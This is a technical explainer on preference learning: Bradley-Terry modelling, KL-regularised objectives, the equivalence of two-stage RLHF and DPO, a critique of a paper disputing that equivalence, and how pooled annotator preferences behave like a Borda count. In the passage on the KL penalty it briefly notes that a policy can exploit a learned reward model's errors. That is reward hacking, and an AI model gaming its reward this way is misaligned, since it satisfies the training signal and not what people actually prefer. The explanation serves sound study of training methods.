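# Equivalent preference-learning objectives and how they differ in training

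## Background: comparisons, rewards and policies

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a model on judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers usually train the language model behind a chatbot first to predict text from a very large corpus, then on example answers written by people, and then on preferences, to adjust how it responds. Each preference comes from a comparison, in which a person, or increasingly another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one.

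Developers can use comparisons to train a model in several ways. They can fit a model that predicts which response in any pair will be preferred. They can learn a reward that scores single responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Or they can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward. Under certain assumptions, these methods lead to the same best model.

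### Why people compare responses and do not score them

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives two chatbots the same request, a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and asks which poem is better. Nobody has a formula for the quality of such a poem that a model could be trained against, and people are inconsistent when they give marks out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent with them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also had trouble getting consistent absolute numbers from labellers, and found in tests on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as such numbers.

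Comparisons can also make the learning problem easier, even when the feedback contains no human error. Christiano and colleagues replaced their human judges with a program that had access to the true score of every clip, then fitted one reward model to the scores and another to comparisons. On simulated robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

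AI judges have a similar weakness. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two AI judges assessed descriptions of how a simulated lander behaved, and both ordered the descriptions more accurately than they scored them. The stronger judge's scores bunched at the extremes (274 descriptions got a 0 and 731 got a 9), which left half of the pairs tied. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), separate scores for two traits of written advice would need about seven judge calls per response to be as reliable as comparisons are with 1.6. Separate scores for general quality were less noisy, so the advantage of comparisons depends on what the judge assesses.

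A comparison doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were useless. Ratings do, as a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences points out, but they have to be calibrated. People may also judge responses differently when they compare them than when they rate them one at a time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for responses shown singly and for responses shown side by side, and the two sets were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings. If so, the choice of format partly determines which preferences a model learns.

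### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the preferred response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is just a name, Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second. The label doesn't record the reason, which could have been the correct name, the caution or the length. Only other pairs can help separate these explanations.

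Real datasets depart slightly from this format. Christiano and colleagues let judges declare a tie, which they recorded as half a vote for each side, and dropped pairs that a judge could not compare. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so this method produces many labels with little effort. But the pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, their reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

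### The Bradley-Terry model

Labellers disagree (those of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time), so a model of preferences has to deal in probabilities. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a scalar reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

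$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88 and a gap of 4 about 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which convert rating gaps into probabilities in the same way. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to roughly 174 Elo points.

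If every pair of responses had the same reward gap, the 73% agreement between labellers would require a gap of about 1.6, not 1. At a gap of 1, each labeller picks the better response with probability 0.73. Two labellers judging independently would then agree only about 61% of the time, because agreement requires both to pick the better response or both to pick the worse one.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the answers written by their labellers had an average reward of zero. The derivation of direct preference optimization depends on this freedom to shift the reward.

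The model is also too confident about pairs with a large reward gap. As the gap grows, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the lower-reward option goes to zero, but people still misread and misclick at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the probability of preferring the higher-reward option from 0.73 to 0.71 for a gap of 1, and caps it at 0.95.

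### Policies and the KL-regularised objective

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in it. The model is therefore a *policy*, which is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

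Preference training starts from a model that can already write, and developers usually want to keep most of what it can do. They hold a frozen copy of the starting model as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the trained policy for departing from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

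In words: draw responses from the trained policy, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the trained policy than under the reference. The result is zero when the two policies are identical, and becomes large when the trained policy favours responses to which the reference gives almost no probability. The *KL-regularised objective* is the expected reward minus this penalty, averaged over prompts:

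$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The reference scores 0.5, with no penalty. A policy that always gives the better response earns a reward of 1 and has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.07 and the policy scores 0.93. With $\beta = 1$, it scores only 0.31, less than the reference, and the best policy gives the better response 73% of the time. This is also the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward gap of 1, because with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, both are the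 logistic function of the gap.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since a learned reward can be badly wrong elsewhere and a policy can exploit the errors. In their experiments on writing style, labellers assessed only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. Training runs with the same $\beta$ could end up at quite different KL divergences from the reference, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen value.

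### Three formulations

A *pairwise preference model* takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first response is better. It need not give each response its own score, which makes it more general than Bradley-Terry. But it only predicts preferences, so a developer must still use its predictions to train a policy. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 evaluations, while scoring each response individually takes 16. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which studies reward models for image generation, also notes that a pairwise model's preference may reverse when the two candidates swap positions, which would give the policy contradictory feedback. The paper uses individual scores to train the policy, and pairwise labels to help train the model that produces those scores.

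*Two-stage RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes preference pairs, a reference policy and a supply of prompts. Its first stage produces an *explicit reward model*, a separate network that gives a whole response one score. The network is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Developers fit it by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

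where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the model puts the winner ahead by 1, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if it puts the winner behind by 1, the pair adds 1.31.

The second stage trains the policy, which writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses whose reward, minus the KL penalty, is higher than expected. This takes reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, and ordinary gradients cannot pass back through the choice of tokens. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Ouyang and colleagues' version needs four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and one that estimates expected reward.

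Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which trains a policy in one stage from the pairs and the reference policy. DPO defines the *implicit reward* of a response as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and fits it to the labels with the same loss that two-stage RLHF uses for its reward model. Training needs no separate reward network and no sampling from the policy.

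### Offline and online data

Preference data is *offline* when the pairs exist before training starts and stay fixed. The responses may come from the reference policy or from other models. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preferred responses in the data for two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the rejected ones came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Data is *online* when the policy being trained, or a recent version of it, writes the responses during training and a person or an automated system judges them as training continues.

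Two-stage RLHF often mixes offline and online data. The human labels can be offline, collected once to fit the reward model, while the responses that the reward model scores are online. The original DPO uses only offline data. *Online DPO* applies the same loss to new pairs of responses from the current or a recent policy, labeled by a reward model or an AI judge.

Early experiments showed that the choice between online and offline labels can matter a great deal or hardly at all. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, their system for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred a summariser trained with online human labels to its offline counterpart 71% of the time. On their simpler style tasks, online and offline training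 did equally well.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

Researchers had studied learning from comparisons for years before Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, combined it with large neural networks in 2017. Their judges compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. One person took less than an hour to make the 900 comparisons used to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and added the KL penalty. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the model's writing style. For summarization they used 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

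In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the full procedure to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and reported that it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. According to Lambert, developers quickly adopted DPO, for Zephyr that October and later for Llama 3 and Tülu 3, largely because it was cheaper and easier to get working.

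DPO's inventors presented it as another way to optimise the same objective as two-stage training, but the choice of formulation seems to matter in practice even though the optimum is the same on paper. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) observes that passing preference data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy adds none. Yet in the comparisons it cites, two-stage training with online samples repeatedly outperforms purely offline methods. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that the proof of equivalence assumes networks able to represent the ideal reward and the ideal policy. In practice, the two networks can differ greatly in size. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

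## Why the formulations are equivalent, and what that assumes

For any reward function, the KL-regularised objective has exactly one best policy, given by a short formula. Solving that formula for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model produces the DPO loss. The derivation uses little more than logarithms and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it, and Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* includes every line of the algebra.

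### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own responses, so the objective is one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

To find the policy that maximises it, multiply the reference probability of every response by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The products are not yet probabilities, because they don't add up to one. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, corrects this:

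$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Put this in place of the reward in the objective, and the reference policy cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

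The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. The KL term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and lowers the objective for every other policy. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and the objective there equals $\beta\log Z$. Each prompt has its own $Z(x)$ and its own optimum, and a policy flexible enough to treat prompts independently can reach all of them.

In this formula, raising a response's reward by $\beta$ multiplies its odds against any other response by $e$, about 2.72. With a very large $\beta$, ordinary reward gaps barely change the odds, so the best policy stays close to the reference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, almost all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

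The best policy is hard to sample from, even with a formula for it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and $Z$ is a sum over all of them. Two-stage RLHF avoids the sum by searching for $\pi^*$ with reinforcement learning.

### From the best policy to the DPO loss

DPO avoids the sum in another way. Write $\hat r_\pi(x,y)$ for the implicit reward of a policy $\pi$, which is $\beta\,[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. With the prompt restored, the rearranged formula is

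$$r(x,y) = \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term contains the sum that nobody can compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$. It cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big).$$

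If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this equation ties them directly to the policy that two-stage RLHF is looking for. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and look for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a statistical model. With $\hat r_\theta$ as the implicit reward of $\pi_\theta$, it amounts to minimising

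$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Each pair requires only the log-probabilities of its two responses under the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training starts. Lambert recommends this because the reference model then takes up no memory during training.

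The cancellation works for rankings as well as pairs. The Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks a favourite, then repeatedly picks a favourite from the remaining options, with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. Every option in a choice carries the same factor of $Z(x)$, so the factor cancels, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for ranked lists.

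### Why rewards are fixed only up to a constant

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the absolute level of the reward for that prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to cooking prompts and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to law prompts would not change any of these comparisons. A learned reward of 5 for one prompt and 2 for another therefore doesn't show that the model handled the first prompt better.

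Comparisons leave only a constant for each prompt undetermined in the reward, and this constant does not affect the optimal policy. Adding $c$ to the rewards for a prompt multiplies every product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and their total by $\exp(c/\beta)$. The factor cancels when each product is divided by the total, so $\pi^*$ is unchanged.

Rafailov and colleagues use this to show that DPO loses no generality by writing rewards as log-ratios. They group reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt. Subtracting its $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any member of a group gives the one member for which $Z(x)$ is one, and that member equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its optimal policy to the reference. The argument requires a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the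 implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where that probability is small.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reward | $\exp(r)$ | Best policy | Implicit reward |
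|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| B | 3 | 20.09 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

The exponentials add up to 30.19, and dividing each by this total gives the best policy. Its expected reward is 2.575 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.266, so it scores 2.309. The reference policy scores 2. Always choosing response B gives a reward of 3 and a penalty of $\log 3$, for a score of 1.90.

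The implicit rewards are the original rewards of 2, 3 and 1 minus $\log Z$, which is 2.309. B still leads A by 1, and A still leads C by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges therefore prefer B to A 73% of the time, A to C 73% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time with either set of rewards.

If the reference and $\beta$ are known, preference probabilities, rewards (up to a constant) and policy log-ratios each determine the other two. In the example, converting each percentage to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, gives reward gaps of 1, 1 and 2. Setting C's reward to zero makes A's 1 and B's 2. Exponentiating and normalising these rewards gives the probabilities 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090 again. Comparing those with the reference gives the log-ratios, which give back the original percentages.

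A different reference changes the best policy without changing any of the comparisons. If the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the best policy gives them 0.611, 0.277 and 0.112. A is now the most likely response, although B still has the highest reward. The implicit rewards are 0.018, 1.018 and −0.982, with the same gaps as before. B's probability increased by the largest factor relative to the reference, but it started too low to exceed A's.

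### Swamy and colleagues' theorems

The three-response example assumes that the exact preference probabilities are known. In practice, developers fit networks to a finite set of labels. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods can still agree, under conditions on what the networks can represent.

Their Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference policy. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. This bonus is equivalent to a penalty for departing from a uniform reference. The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent exactly those functions that are log-probabilities of some policy in the policy class, and that both stages of training find the true optimum. Under these assumptions, fitting the policy directly to the preference pairs gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and optimising against it.

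With the reference policy restored and $\beta = 1$, two-stage RLHF and DPO give the same policy (Theorem 2.3). This result also assumes realizability, which means that the policy class must contain both the policy that minimises the DPO loss among all possible policies and the one that minimises the same loss without the reference terms.

The proof relies on the fact that the way a model is written down doesn't affect its maximum-likelihood fit. If a coin lands heads 73 times in 100, a statistician can estimate its probability of heads as 0.73 or, equivalently, its log-odds as 0.995. Likewise, a reward model and a policy's log-probabilities are two ways of writing a function that scores responses. If both can represent the same set of functions, minimising the same loss on the same pairs gives the same function.

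For the reinforcement learning stage, Swamy and colleagues show that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as finding the policy in the policy class with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution proportional to $\exp(r)$. The fitted reward is the log-probability of a policy in that class, so this distribution is that policy. Its KL divergence from the target is therefore zero, and reinforcement learning returns it unchanged. With a reference policy, the target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)$, which is the DPO solution under the realizability assumption.

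Both theorems hold even when the data are scarce or poor. With ten badly labelled pairs, the two methods would still have the same optima, though those optima could be bad. Swamy and colleagues assume a single best fit to simplify the proofs, but they note that when several functions fit equally well, the argument applies to the whole set of solutions. Two training runs could then settle on different solutions from that set.

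The theorems also cover only where training ends, not how hard it is to get there. Converting a policy into a reward takes a logarithm, but the reverse requires reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain why online training beat offline training in most of their experiments.

### The assumptions

Five assumptions together guarantee that both methods reach the policy that is best for people's true preferences:

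- *One reward scale.* Every label comes from the Bradley-Terry model with a single reward function. Preferences that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, have no such function.
- *Sufficient model capacity.* The reward model can represent the true reward, up to a constant per prompt, and the policy can represent the optimum.
- *Unlimited data.* There are enough labels for the observed frequencies to match the underlying probabilities.
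- *Exact optimisation.* Each training stage reaches the true optimum of its objective.
- *Full coverage.* The reference gives every response some probability, and the comparisons connect all the responses to one another, directly or through a chain.

If judges compare A with B and A with C, those comparisons form a chain between B and C, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the gap between them by addition. If they never judge C, no chain links it to A or B, and the data determine only the ratio between A and B. With a uniform reference, a policy that gives C a probability of 0.9 then fits the comparisons just as well as one that gives it 0.09, provided that B remains 2.72 times as likely as A. The data would also leave C's score in a separate reward model undetermined, so the result would depend on how each network generalises.

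The methods can agree with each other even when the labels are few or inconsistent with any single reward. Swamy and colleagues' theorems require only matching model classes, realizability, exact optimisation and the existence of a best fit. This makes failures of the assumptions harder to interpret. A shortage of data may harm both methods equally, or it may harm one more because its network generalises differently. If the model classes don't match, the methods can give different results even with unlimited data.

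### Must the optimum favour the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this list is incomplete, because the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. They find that 45.5% of pairs violate this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard preference dataset with $\beta = 0.1$. If they are right, the equivalence often fails.

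Their argument concerns the log-ratio between the two responses within a single policy,

$$\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x),$$

which is positive when the policy is more likely to produce the preferred response. Let $\Delta r$ be the true reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The formula for the best policy gives

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

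If the reference strongly favours the rejected response, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is very negative and the reward may not be enough to offset it. Ruling this out requires $\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$ for every pair, the condition Yang and colleagues propose. Where this condition fails, they say, RLHF settles at a negative log-ratio while DPO keeps increasing the log-ratio, so the methods have different objectives. They add that DPO's gradients become too weak to raise the log-ratio past zero, which leaves the policy in what they call an undesirable region, where it is better than the reference but still more likely to give the rejected response than the preferred one.

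The skewed reference in the three-response example breaks their condition. It gives B a probability of 0.1 and A a probability of 0.6, so $\delta_{\text{ref}} = \log(0.1/0.6) = -1.79$. The reward gap of 1 raises this only to −0.79, so the RLHF optimum gives A a higher probability than B, although judges prefer B 73% of the time.

What would DPO do with unlimited labels for this pair? Let the policy be *tabular*, meaning that it stores a separate probability for every response and can represent any distribution. Write $m = \beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\text{ref}})$ for the gap between the implicit rewards, and $p = \sigma(\Delta r)$ for the proportion of judgements in favour of B. The other judgements, a proportion $1-p$, favour A, so the average loss is

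$$-\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

This average loss is smallest when $\sigma(m) = p$, so $m = \Delta r$ and $\delta_\pi = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$. DPO therefore has the same optimum as RLHF, a log-ratio of −0.79. The derivation holds whether the optimal log-ratio is positive or negative. The average loss is 0.582 at this optimum, and raising the log-ratio to zero, which makes A and B equally likely, would increase it to 0.636.

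Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their proof counts only the judgements in which the better response wins. Without the 27% of judgements that favour A, moving the log-ratio from −0.79 to zero appears to cut the loss from 0.313 to 0.154, and raising it further would cut the loss more. But this step also applies when their condition holds, so if it were valid, DPO and RLHF would never share an optimum, even where their theorem says they do. They acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and another of their proofs gives DPO's optimum as $\delta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$.

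The argument about weak gradients needs correcting as well. The gradient of the DPO loss for a pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta} - \delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The logistic term is a weight between 0 and 1. Training normally starts from the reference policy, where $\delta_{\pi_\theta} = \delta_{\text{ref}}$, so the weight starts at $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ for every pair, however skewed the reference is. Yang and colleagues write that the weight is small when $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is sufficiently negative, but this does not hold at that starting point.

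Yang and colleagues are right that the weight shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference. In their data, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ has a standard deviation of 46.7. For a pair that starts at −46.7 with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight would fall to 0.009 by the time the two responses became equally likely. A run of ordinary length may well stop before then, and with unlimited labels it should, since the RLHF optimum for such a pair is also negative and so lies inside the region they call undesirable.

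### What survives of the objection

Yang and colleagues are right that the KL-regularised optimum can favour rejected responses. DPO measures improvement over the reference, so a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the policy is more likely to give the preferred response than the rejected one. But RLHF has the same property, as they acknowledge. The property comes from the objective that both methods share, and a developer who dislikes it can reduce $\beta$, choose a better reference or change the objective. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the effect of the reward gap and moves the optimal log-ratio from −0.79 to 0.21.

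It is less clear how much the 45.5% figure matters. The rewards in their measurement add only 0.20 to the log-ratio on average, which means a reward gap of 0.02 when $\beta = 0.1$. If that were a true Bradley-Terry reward, judges would prefer the better response in a typical pair only 50.5% of the time, so the scores are probably on some other scale. Correcting the scale would lower the figure, but perhaps not by much, since even a reward gap of 1 adds only 10 to log-ratios whose standard deviation is 46.7. Part of that spread probably reflects length. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response tends to have a lower probability whether or not it is better.

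A more serious problem arises when each pair has a single hard label. If one judge has compared A and B once and chosen B, the data contain no vote for A to limit the log-ratio. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, so a tabular policy has no finite optimum. Yang and colleagues describe this case when they say that DPO's optimum lies at infinity. Adding a few labels per pair helps only partly, because with a true preference probability of 73%, three independent judges still all agree 41% of the time.

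The problem arises whether $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is positive or negative, though, so the proposed condition doesn't identify the pairs it affects. RLHF can have the same problem. A tabular reward model fitted to the same label would also increase its reward gap without limit, and the best policy for an infinite gap never gives the rejected response. Yang and colleagues find a difference because they compare DPO fitted to one label with RLHF that already has the true, finite reward.

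Real two-stage training falls between these cases. A developer can stop fitting the reward model while its reward gaps are still moderate. The KL-regularised objective then has a finite optimum, however long the policy trains. DPO fits the labels by moving the policy itself, so longer training on hard labels can keep moving the policy away from the reference. Raheja and Pochhi argue that DPO overfits more easily than PPO because it enforces the KL constraint only at its optimum, not during training.

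Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the policy must raise preferred responses further. They tested it with deliberately poor references, made by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers with a baseline's, DPO's length-adjusted win rate from these references was between 15% and 17%, while CPO's was between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that a margin can help when the reference is poor, but it isn't evidence that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because the experiment did not include two-stage RLHF from the same references and CPO departs from the shared objective by design.

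## When preferences do not fit a single reward scale

When developers pool labels from people who disagree, there may be no single reward that explains all the labels. Two-stage RLHF and DPO can still reach the same policy. That policy is a compromise between the annotators, and it may not be the compromise the developers would have chosen.

### How pooled preferences lose a common scale

Suppose 100 annotators compare three responses, A, B and C. Of the annotators, 51 rank A first, B second and C third. The other 49 rank B first, C second and A third. Every annotator is consistent and makes no mistakes.

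| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce the middle column. A 51% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04, so A's reward would have to be 0.04 above B's and 0.04 above C's. That would make B and C equal, yet all 100 annotators prefer B to C. The last column shows the best fit when each pair appears equally often, which comes from rewards of 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. This fit ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

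Pooling annotators' preferences can also produce a cycle. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts a 50% split on every pair.

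In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that some reward can match the direction of every majority if and only if the majorities do not form a cycle. The 51/49 example has no cycle, so rewards that rank A above B above C would match every majority. Maximum likelihood gives different rewards because it fits the percentages as well as the directions.

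Liu and colleagues prove that, if at least three labellers draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This doesn't show that cycles are common among the pairs developers collect, or that they involve the best responses. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found intransitive preferences in human data, but the 51/49 example shows that a single scale can fail even when preferences are transitive.

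Differences between people are only one source of the problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the annotator was, which instructions they followed, and even the day of the week if it affects their answers.

### Why the fit ranks B first

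The condition that a best fit must satisfy explains the ranking. Suppose that a developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a distribution $D$. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives, for each response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for $y$ against a randomly drawn opponent, and the right side is its actual win rate (a response drawn against itself counts as half a win). The fit has to match each response's overall win rate, but it can get individual pairs wrong. In the table, it overstates B's support against A and A's support against C by 18 percentage points each, and understates B's support against C by the same amount. These errors cancel in each response's overall win rate.

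The predicted win rate rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the highest actual win rate gets the highest reward. If all 100 annotators judge all three pairs, A wins 102 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 149 and C wins 49. Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting with hidden context produces the same ranking as the Borda count when developers sample pairs uniformly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the more general proof above in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo.

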